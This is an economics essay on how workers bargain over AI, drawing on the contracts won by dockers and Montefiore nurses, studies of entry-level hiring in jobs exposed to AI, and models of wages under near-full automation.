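The job guarantee is weaker than it sounds. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, cranes make part of each movement automatically, and an employer can assign several of them to one worker, who lifts and places containers by video. Each traditional crane needs at least one operator. The added jobs at Bayonne are in maintenance, so they may not go to the operators who lose theirs, and Labor Notes concludes that a semi-automated crane still needs less labour than an ordinary one. Virginia's port, which already had 116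 semi-automated cranes, planned to buy 36 more.

The dockers also won a larger share of container royalties, which shippers have paid them since 1960 to make up for the work that containers removed. Employers had been keeping half of the royalties above a set tonnage, but under the new contract they pay on every ton. This could bring workers at busy ports tens of thousands of dollars more a year. The union takes 10 per cent of royalties in dues, compared with 0.9 per cent of ordinary pay, so its leaders had their own reason to favour this form of payment.

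The ILA's earlier refusal of semi-automation turned out to be a bargaining position, since the union accepted the cranes in return for jobs and money. It did not trade away its ban on fully automated equipment, which is a clearer case of blocking a machine. Fortune (2025) reports that employers complain American ports lag behind automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. If they are right, importers and their customers pay part of the cost of the ban.

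### Twelve nurses in the Bronx

On 12 January 2026 about 15,000 nurses at New York's richest private hospitals went on strike. Those at Montefiore, in the Bronx, returned on 14 February. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), reported pay rises of more than 12 per cent over three years and the first safeguards on AI in all its contracts at these hospitals.

The new contract bars Montefiore from requiring nurses to use AI that would "conflict with or override" their reasonable clinical decisions. If AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing, managers must meet with the union to discuss avoiding this. WSWS (2026), a socialist news site hostile to the union's leaders, objected in February that the contract did not stop AI from eliminating nurses' jobs.

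The test came within weeks at Montefiore, where twelve nurses worked in utilization review, reading patients' records and making the case to insurers that they should pay for treatment. When the nurses returned from the strike, managers told them to use a service from the company Datavant. The nurses thought it was meant to clear the backlog, according to Prism's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* (2026). On 6 May they learned that the hospital planned to eliminate their posts, and in early July it did.

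Montefiore called the union's account inaccurate. A spokesperson described Datavant's product as a nonclinical tool for paperwork and did not say whether it used AI, though Datavant's website describes the company as an AI platform. Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) reports that Montefiore's executives also argue the clause may not apply because they do not know which technology Datavant uses for this work. The nurses filed a grievance because the hospital had not met with them first. They later filed another because they suspect that managers are now doing some of the work Datavant was supposed to take over.

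The clause applies only if the employer uses "artificial intelligence", and an employer that buys a service from another company can claim not to know whether that company uses it. A clause requiring talks before the hospital gave utilization review to any contractor or machine would not have had this gap.

An ordinary seniority rule helped the twelve nurses more, because it lets displaced staff claim other posts in the hospital. None had to leave Montefiore, though some chose to retire. One of the twelve, Marilyn Shuler, had worked there for almost 40 years.

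### A say in the decision

Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer that also runs hospitals, tried to settle these questions before the software arrived. Its 2025 agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions covers about 62,000 workers. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes more than 150 hours of talks on AI. The two sides disagreed mainly over how early to involve workers. The unions wanted to help decide which problems needed a technical solution, while managers worried about confidentiality and pointed out that different parts of the organisation made technology decisions.

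They agreed on a task force of five managers and five union representatives, which hears about planned systems and makes recommendations. More than 3,500 existing teams of staff and managers will also propose uses for AI. A follow-up article, MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*, reports that front-line workers were more receptive to AI when the reassurance came from union representatives they knew, which gives employers a practical reason to want a union involved.

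Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark, but Kochan had presented the framework for worker involvement to both sides before the talks. The agreement is also too new to show whether managers will follow advice they dislike.

Other employers have resisted union demands on AI. Harvard rejected an AI clause proposed by a union at the university. Under the *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Harvard may use AI "in its sole discretion" and the union may raise concerns in a committee. In Ontario, public-sector unions have brought AI into contract talks, but an arbitration ruling showed that employers were resisting, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

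| Workers | What the employer must do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers | Pay anyone revising an AI script as its first writer | License scripts for AI training without paying writers |
| East Coast dockers | Get agreement or go to arbitration; add a job per semi-automated crane | Use fewer people per crane |
| Montefiore nurses | Meet the union if AI reduces staffing | Go ahead after the meeting |
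| Kaiser Permanente staff | Share plans with a joint task force | Reject its recommendations |
| Harvard union | Hear concerns in a committee | Use AI as it chooses |
| Solid State Books staff | Avoid replacing workers with AI | Use AI to assist them |

Workers with more power to stop production mostly won stronger versions of these terms. The dockers, who can shut down a coast's ports, won a veto that only an arbitrator can override. The bookshop is an exception, with the strictest clause in the table and only seven union members. But few bookshops expect AI to unpack boxes and serve customers, so the owner probably gave up little by agreeing to it.

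### What the polls measure

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026 as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), which cites the Quinnipiac figure, and found more negative than positive views in every one.

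These results do not show how many people oppose AI at work. Somebody can think AI is developing too fast because they worry about fraud, schoolchildren or jobs, and still use it every day. People are also more likely to express concern when a question mentions human survival, and "somewhat concerned" is easy to say. But if even half of the 73 per cent mean it, far more people fear catastrophe than work in any threatened trade, and a theory of resistance based on lost wages would miss much of it.

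Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. The difference could reflect self-interest, since rich countries have more office work for AI to take over. It could equally reflect the last thirty years, when new technology arrived alongside fast-rising incomes in much of Asia and slow wage growth in much of the West.

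### Do people oppose AI where they stand to lose?

Caprettini and Voth could study the Swing riots by comparing parishes that had threshing machines with parishes that did not. The closest modern equivalent is to ask workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI what they think of it.

In *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (2023), the Pew Research Center used a survey from December 2022 and found that workers in the more exposed industries were often more hopeful about AI. In information and technology, 32 per cent thought AI would help them personally more than it hurt them, and 11 per cent thought the opposite. This counts against self-interest as an explanation of workers' views only if exposure means loss. Pew called a job exposed if AI could either replace or assist with its main activities, and a programmer who expected AI to assist with the work had no reason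 to object.

Programmers' views may have changed as the tools improved. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, wrote in October 2026 that many of his colleagues were "righteously angry" about AI. He was describing essays and online arguments, which attract angry people, but self-interested programmers could be expected to turn from hope to anger as AI went from assisting them to competing with them.

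Older evidence on automation in general is clearer. Aina Gallego, Alexander Kuo and colleagues surveyed workers in Spain for *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022). Most thought that new technology had been good for their work, but those whose jobs were easier to automate were more negative, as self-interest would predict. The worried workers wanted the government to slow the technology down, but they were not noticeably more in favour of compensation, such as more generous benefits. As in the cloth example, a worker who doubts that the payments will last has good reason to prefer a delay, though an economist might call that preference luddite.

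Telling people about the threat from automation seems to change their beliefs more than their politics. In three experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave some American workers information about automation's present and future effects. These workers became more convinced that it threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change, and they were no more likely to support policies that would prepare workers for automation.

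This is hard to reconcile with a simple theory in which workers calculate their losses and then demand a remedy. Zhang's subjects may have believed the threat was to other people's jobs. Or their opinions on welfare and trade may be tied to party loyalty, which a few paragraphs in a survey will not shift. Zhang also did not offer them a contract clause to vote on. The writers, dockers and nurses had a specific employer, a specific machine and a ballot, which made it much easier to act on their interests.

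### The quarrel over the name

ITIF complained that "AI Luddites" would slow growth. Goedecke (2026), in *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI*, instead accuses programmers of hypocrisy. He argues that commercial software is valuable because it does work that someone would otherwise pay a person to do. Programmers helped to eliminate typing pools, travel agencies and video rental shops, and did well out of it. If automation is wrong, he says, they should have objected then, and they have no grounds to complain now.

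In his view, programmers resemble the mechanics who built the power looms more than the weavers whom the looms ruined. He points out that British mechanics faced the same fate in 1852, when employers wanted unskilled men to run improved machine tools. *The Times* called their protest "merely the cry of the handloom weavers". The mechanics went back to work within months, when their money ran out.

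The employers locked the men out, but the mechanics' union survived its defeat and became one of the strongest in Victorian Britain. Skilled engineers did not disappear as handloom weavers did.

Goedecke adds several qualifications. He excuses anyone who has not personally profited from automation, which would cover a graduate still looking for a first job. He accepts that people can oppose AI for other reasons, and says he does not know whether technology has been good on balance, though he leans towards thinking the Industrial Revolution was. He is harsher about programmers who deny that AI can write working software, a denial that is plainly wrong in late 2026.

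His argument shows at most that programmers do not deserve sympathy. They could be hypocrites and still be right about their own prospects, and having automated other people's jobs does not make their demands for severance pay or a slower transition any worse for the public.

Other writers have taken up the Luddites as a model. Logan, Nichols and Garcia (2025), in *Teach like a Luddite*, point out that companies have promised since 1926 that automatic testing machines would save teachers time, with mixed results at best. They recommend local tactics, networks of allies and some playfulness. They want schools to decide what they are trying to teach before choosing a tool, and to refuse tools that do not help. San Francisco's teachers, who struck in February 2026, won some protection against AI, but Brown (2026), in *SF Educators Win Protections Against AI, but Tech Expansion Continues*, stresses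 that the district's use of technology kept growing.

Logan and colleagues say that the Luddites objected to how owners used machines, not to the machines themselves. This is truer of Nottinghamshire than of Yorkshire, but the case for teachers depends on whether AI improves learning, not on the history. The failures of 1926 and 1972 are weak evidence about much more capable software.

In an interview in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back* (Hayes, 2026), Alex Hanna, a sociologist who runs a project called the Luddite Lab, says employers use AI "as a cudgel against the working class". Hayes adds that employers use AI more often to watch, control and devalue workers than to eliminate their jobs. In the bargaining model, the threat of replacement alone could devalue workers, even if the employer never bought the software.

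### Three questions for the Montefiore nurses

The twelve nurses had good reason to expect a loss. They lost their posts within five months of returning from the strike, and the seniority rule only reduced the harm. A nurse who has spent years reviewing records may find ward work much harder at the end of her career.

It is less clear whether resisting could reduce the loss. By early December 2026 the AI clause had not restored any of the posts, though the grievances were still open. The older rule on displacement had kept the nurses employed. They might have done even better if they had known about Datavant before the strike ended, while the hospital still needed them back.

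The gain to society is the hardest part to judge. NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) warns that software may drop complicated cases, so that insurers never approve a patient's surgery. That would be a serious harm, but it is a forecast, and neither the union's statement nor the hospital's reply to Prism gave approval rates from before and after the change. Even if Datavant wins more approvals, part of the hospital's gain is money that insurers lose. The saving to society is the labour of twelve experienced nurses, which is worth most if they move to understaffed wards.

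Nurses also say they are defending patients. National Nurses United, NYSNA's parent union, reported in 2024 that 12 per cent of the members it surveyed had AI in their shift handovers, and that 48 per cent of those said its assessments did not match their own. Either the nurses or the software could have been wrong, and a union has an interest in finding faults. But a bad handover can harm a patient whatever the nurse's motive for objecting to the software.

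### Opponents whose own job is not at stake

The same three questions apply fairly well to neighbours of a data centre, if loss includes noise and higher bills. The harm is concentrated on the neighbours while the benefits spread to users everywhere, and a developer could compensate them, for instance by paying for new power lines. Blocking the project may only move it to the next county, which helps the neighbours but not the people there.

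The questions fit the campaign for a pause much less well. Its supporters expect a loss that would fall on everyone, including the companies' owners, so they are not defending one group's interest against society's, and there is nobody left to compensate. Their dispute with the companies is about how dangerous the technology is. Hostility to machines is unlikely to explain why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work made modern AI possible, signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

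Campaigners for a pause share one problem with a town that bans a machine. If one company or country stops, others can carry on, and the danger remains. A veto over automation protects dockers even if Rotterdam automates, whereas a pause needs agreement from nearly everyone who can build the most advanced systems.

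## Whether AI will repeat the earlier pattern

Economists who expect wages to recover from AI and workers who expect to share the handloom weavers' fate both base their predictions on what happened with earlier machines. But the recovery after 1840 depended on conditions that AI may change. Each machine did one kind of work, so the people it displaced could look for work it couldn't do. Machines spread slowly, partly because someone had to build every loom and a mill to house it. Employers still needed workers, so the grandchildren of displaced workers could win what their grandparents had lost. By late 2026 AI had put few people out of work, but it had probably made it harder for some people to start their careers.

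### Beginners in America

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks, and compared employment before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

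Employment in these firms rose by about 6 per cent overall and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The same gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

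Young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell mostly because employers hired fewer beginners. Fewer young people left or lost these jobs than before, and basic pay changed much less than employment. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. In occupations where people use AI as an assistant, employment held steady or grew, especially among older workers.

This reverses the pattern of the Industrial Revolution, when older artisans' skills lost their value and young people went into the factories. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge people pick up on the job. New graduates have mostly textbook knowledge to offer.

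The researchers who used ADP's data do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap in young people's employment between more and less exposed occupations. Those occupations were already diverging around the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's sample, which contains more large firms. In one version of the comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Allowing for how many graduates work in each occupation cuts the difference to 9 points. Allowing for interest rates and remote work as well cuts it to 8, and zero is within the margin of error. But the education adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, because AI is good at much of what graduates do.

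Remote work is a rival explanation, since firms may be slower to hire beginners who won't work alongside colleagues in person. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts to argue that blaming AI is premature, because the jobs exposed to AI are largely ones people can do from home. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, the gap only fell from 18 points to 15. Remote work is therefore unlikely to fully explain the gap in the ADP data.

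### Why France and Canada seem to disagree

*Generative AI* (October 2026), a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, counted people starting and leaving permanent jobs. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28 per cent between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations, such as translation and journalism, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed jobs. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) adds that the gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks with age.

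Yet firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people as other firms, partly because fewer young people left. Endings of permanent contracts fell by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations, against 6 per cent in the least exposed. If 100 young people a year used to start work in an exposed occupation and 100 used to leave, 72 would now start and 77 would leave, a net loss of only five. It is also unclear whether the fall in hiring or the fall in departures came first. Firms may be hiring less because they use AI, or because fewer people are resigning.

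Statistics Canada's findings are more reassuring. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of a job's exposure to AI. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* notes that growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49. A later Statistics Canada study found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. MoneySense summarizes the conclusion in its headline, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

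Other factors also weakened Canada's job market, including trade disputes with the United States. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, put unemployment among 15- to 19-year-olds at over 20 per cent by the middle of 2026 and attributed nearly all of the recent rise to weak hiring. Teenagers mostly serve food and stack shelves, which chatbots do not do.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for a gap between exposed and unexposed jobs in a narrow age group, while the January study in Canada used an age band eleven years wider, in which teenagers' troubles could hide those of new graduates. Falling hiring in unexposed jobs doesn't rule out an effect from AI, because the size of the gap is what matters. In France, hiring fell even in the least exposed occupations, but the most exposed did far worse. Bank of Canada economists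 found that unemployed Canadians had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations, with no matching rise in job losses, but they date the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

Nobody in these countries has found mass dismissals, and in the United States and France the losses fall on people trying to get hired. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes the same pattern in Sweden, although it attributes the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weaker economy. AI probably accounts for some of the gap in entry-level jobs, but any estimate of how much is still a guess.

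### Wages when machines can do nearly everything

Employment in 2026 is weak evidence of what would happen if AI could do almost all work. In the basic task model, the wage equals labour's share of tasks multiplied by output per worker. If that share shrinks towards zero while output per worker grows without limit, the formula alone does not determine where the wage ends up.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how automation affects wages. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can do. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over harder ones each year. Automation lowers wages by pushing workers into the tasks that remain. Investment in machines and buildings raises wages by increasing output and the demand for those tasks. If there is always a large enough supply of harder tasks,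 wages can keep rising indefinitely, as they have on the whole since 1840. If there is a hardest human task and machines reach it, wages collapse.

Wages can collapse before full automation if automation outpaces investment, because displaced workers crowd into too few tasks, much as displaced weavers crowded into framework knitting. In Korinek and Suh's scenario with full automation after about twenty years, wages rise at first and then fall, so a worker who judged AI by the first decade would conclude that the optimists were right.

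Even then, wages need not fall to zero. Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on the task model, explains why in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). Once machines can do any job, an employer will pay a person up to what it would cost to have a computer do the same work. Computers have other profitable uses, so their time always costs something. In the long run, Restrepo expects output to depend simply on the total amount of computing, with each person counting as a certain quantity of it:

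output = value of a unit of computing × (computers + people measured as computers)

Suppose 100 workers can each do as much as one unit of computing, which produces £500 worth of goods a week.

| Units of computing | Weekly output | Weekly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £100,000 | £500 | 50% |
| 900 | £500,000 | £500 | 10% |
| 9,900 | £5,000,000 | £500 | 1% |

The wage stays the same while the labour share shrinks towards zero, because all other income grows. If the workers had earned £700 a week when their skills were scarce, they would now be £200 a week poorer in an economy fifty times larger than the one in the first row. If they owned the 9,900 units equally, each would receive £49,500 a week on top of the wage, so at that point who owns the units matters much more than the wage.

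Restrepo expects machines to eventually do all the work that must expand for the economy to keep growing. He does not expect everyone to stop working, because people may keep some of the work that can stay small without limiting growth, which might include live comedy. But growth would continue without people's work, which is the meaning of his title.

Another reason to doubt that pay would vanish is that people could ignore the machines and work for one another, as they do now, if the machines' owners offered them less than they could earn that way. This only works if they can still afford land, energy and tools. Korinek and Suh warn that wages could fall further if some inputs are in fixed supply, because growing use of machines would raise the price of those inputs. Labourers faced a similar problem in 1830, when threshing machines caused more unrest where landowners had enclosed the commons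 and left them with nothing to fall back on.

### Smaller gains and better jobs

Daron Acemoglu expects much less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise productivity across the American economy by no more than 0.66 per cent in ten years. He reckoned that about a fifth of tasks were exposed to AI and that automation would be profitable in 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. AI would cut the cost of these tasks by about 14.4 per cent, and 4.6 per cent of 14.4 per cent is 0.66 per cent.

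The formula is reasonable, but its inputs are out of date. The 23 per cent came from research on image recognition, and the cost saving came from experiments in which early chatbots helped people write or answer customers. In late 2026, AI agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. If AI could do 20 per cent of tasks profitably and cut their cost by 40 per cent, the same formula would give 8 per cent.

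Acemoglu's low estimate of the productivity gains from AI may still be right for the next few years, since firms have been slow to benefit. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67 per cent of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of the year, but only 31 per cent of those firms had seen productivity gains. If he is right, that would be bad for workers, because in the task model, machines only slightly cheaper than the people they replace do the most harm to wages.

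The French firms' expectations also bear on whether cheaper goods will restore jobs. Genre and Parpais found that the firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their prices. If they are right about prices, customers will not have much more to spend and the firms will keep the savings. However, firms are poor judges of this. Lancashire manufacturers did not plan to sell cloth for less, but competition made them do it.

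Earlier French evidence was more encouraging. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* that firms grew in both sales and staff after adopting AI, and that even occupations that AI could supposedly replace expanded. Employment fell where firms used AI for administrative work. However, the study covers adoption before ChatGPT, and a firm can grow by taking customers from rivals that then shrink.

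David Autor makes the most hopeful case for workers in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), which argues that AI could guide people with some training through decisions that only doctors, lawyers or engineers now make. His example is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with extra training who diagnoses and prescribes. If AI made such jobs more common, it would raise the value of ordinary workers' labour and make expensive services cheaper. History gives his argument some support, since he and his colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940.

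Autor's case is strongest in jobs where a person must be physically present or take legal responsibility. It is weaker in office work, where an AI that can guide a beginner through a task can increasingly do the task itself. The ADP figures only partly fit his argument. Among workers over 40, employment grew with the use of AI as an assistant, but beginners did not gain.

New tasks may also protect workers from automation for less time than they used to. After railways created the job of signalman, engineers took decades to invent a machine that could do it. A general AI system can attempt a new office task as soon as somebody thinks of it. Autor's 60 per cent therefore shows that economies keep creating new work, but not how much of that work will need people.

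### Faster and broader than the power loom

Eighteen years after Horrocks's loom of 1802, power looms wove only a tenth of Britain's cotton cloth, and they took about twelve more years to reach half. Weavers' pay fell sooner, but a man who took up the trade in 1802 still had more than a decade of decent earnings. By contrast, a student who began a four-year computing degree in the autumn of 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared, graduated in 2026 into a job market that had already changed.

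Use of AI spread so fast because a firm can try the software on computers it already has, without needing a mill. In a Statistics Canada survey, the share of workers using generative AI rose by 7 percentage points between March and July 2025. But using a tool is a much lower bar than weaving half the country's cloth with it. Many French firms were only experimenting, and 38 per cent named a lack of uses as the main obstacle to doing more.

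AI has also improved faster than power looms, which took nearly twenty years to double their speed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a software engineering test on which the best AI score rose from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024. These measures are not directly comparable, but a programmer who decided in 2023 that the tools were no threat would have had reason to reconsider within about a year.

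The difference in breadth may matter more for wages. Handloom weavers made up about a tenth of Britain's male workforce in 1820. In the ADP sample, the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI employed 57 per cent of the workers aged 22 to 25. Many of those jobs will survive, but a beginner who gives up on programming may find that employers are also hiring fewer bookkeepers and customer service workers.

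People would then turn to work that AI cannot yet do, such as plumbing or care. Suppose 40 per cent of workers have office jobs and a quarter of them lose those jobs. A tenth of the workforce then moves into the other 60 per cent of jobs, which raises the number of people competing for them by a sixth. Pay in those jobs would fall unless customers spent much more on such services. Customers might do so, since cheaper software and legal advice would leave them with more money. Earlier displaced workers rarely faced this problem on the same scale. When Swedish typists and American telephone operators lost their occupations, most others carried on as before.

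Firms still have to reorganise before they gain much from AI, the law often requires a person to sign off, and data centres take time to build and connect to the grid. These constraints slow AI down and give workers time to bargain, though nobody can say how much time.

### Bargaining while workers are still needed

The croppers' grandchildren earned more than the croppers, partly because employers still needed workers. Workers had no power in 1811, but they later formed unions and won the vote, which let them claim a share of the gains, which had gone to others during Engels' pause. If AI came to do nearly all work, a strike would cost employers little, so workers who had waited would have little bargaining power. Reaching an agreement early, as New York's printers did and London's did not, may therefore be worth more than it was in 1811.

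A promise that relies on future strikes would be worth little in such an economy. Workers would do better to ask for something that lasts, such as shares in the company, a public fund that owns part of the machines, or a tax written into law. In the earlier example, doubling every worker's £500 wage would take half of output at the start but only 1 per cent at the end, because the labour share shrinks. The difficulty is making the owners pay. The most obvious means is the vote, which hardly any machine-breaker had.

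If new tasks appear quickly, however, opponents who block AI would miss out on better jobs and cheaper services. Suppose a worker earns £600 a week, and AI will raise this to £700 if good new work appears and cut it to £400 if it does not. Blocking AI keeps the wage at £600. Under a bargain, the worker accepts AI, is guaranteed £550 a week if good new work does not appear, and pays £20 a week if it does.

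| | New work appears | New work does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Accept AI without terms | £700 | £400 |
| Block AI | £600 | £600 |
| Bargain | £680 | £550 |

On average, the bargain beats accepting AI without terms if the worker thinks the bad outcome is at least 12 per cent likely, and it beats blocking unless that chance is above about 62 per cent. So people who disagree sharply about AI could sensibly want the same contract. But if the worker expects the guarantee to hold only half the time, blocking becomes the better choice once the bad outcome is more than about 39 per cent likely. This assumes that blocking works. A ban in one firm or country may only send the work to another, leaving the worker with neither the £600 nor the new job.

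The people with the most to lose so far are poorly placed to make such a bargain. A 22-year-old who hasn't been hired has no contract to improve and usually no union. Experienced staff, whose jobs have held up, could negotiate a promise to keep training beginners, but they would be using their bargaining power to help strangers. Governments could instead pay firms to take on trainees. This subsidy would make sense if employers are saving money by not training experts they will later need, but it would be wasted if AI could soon do the experts' jobs too.
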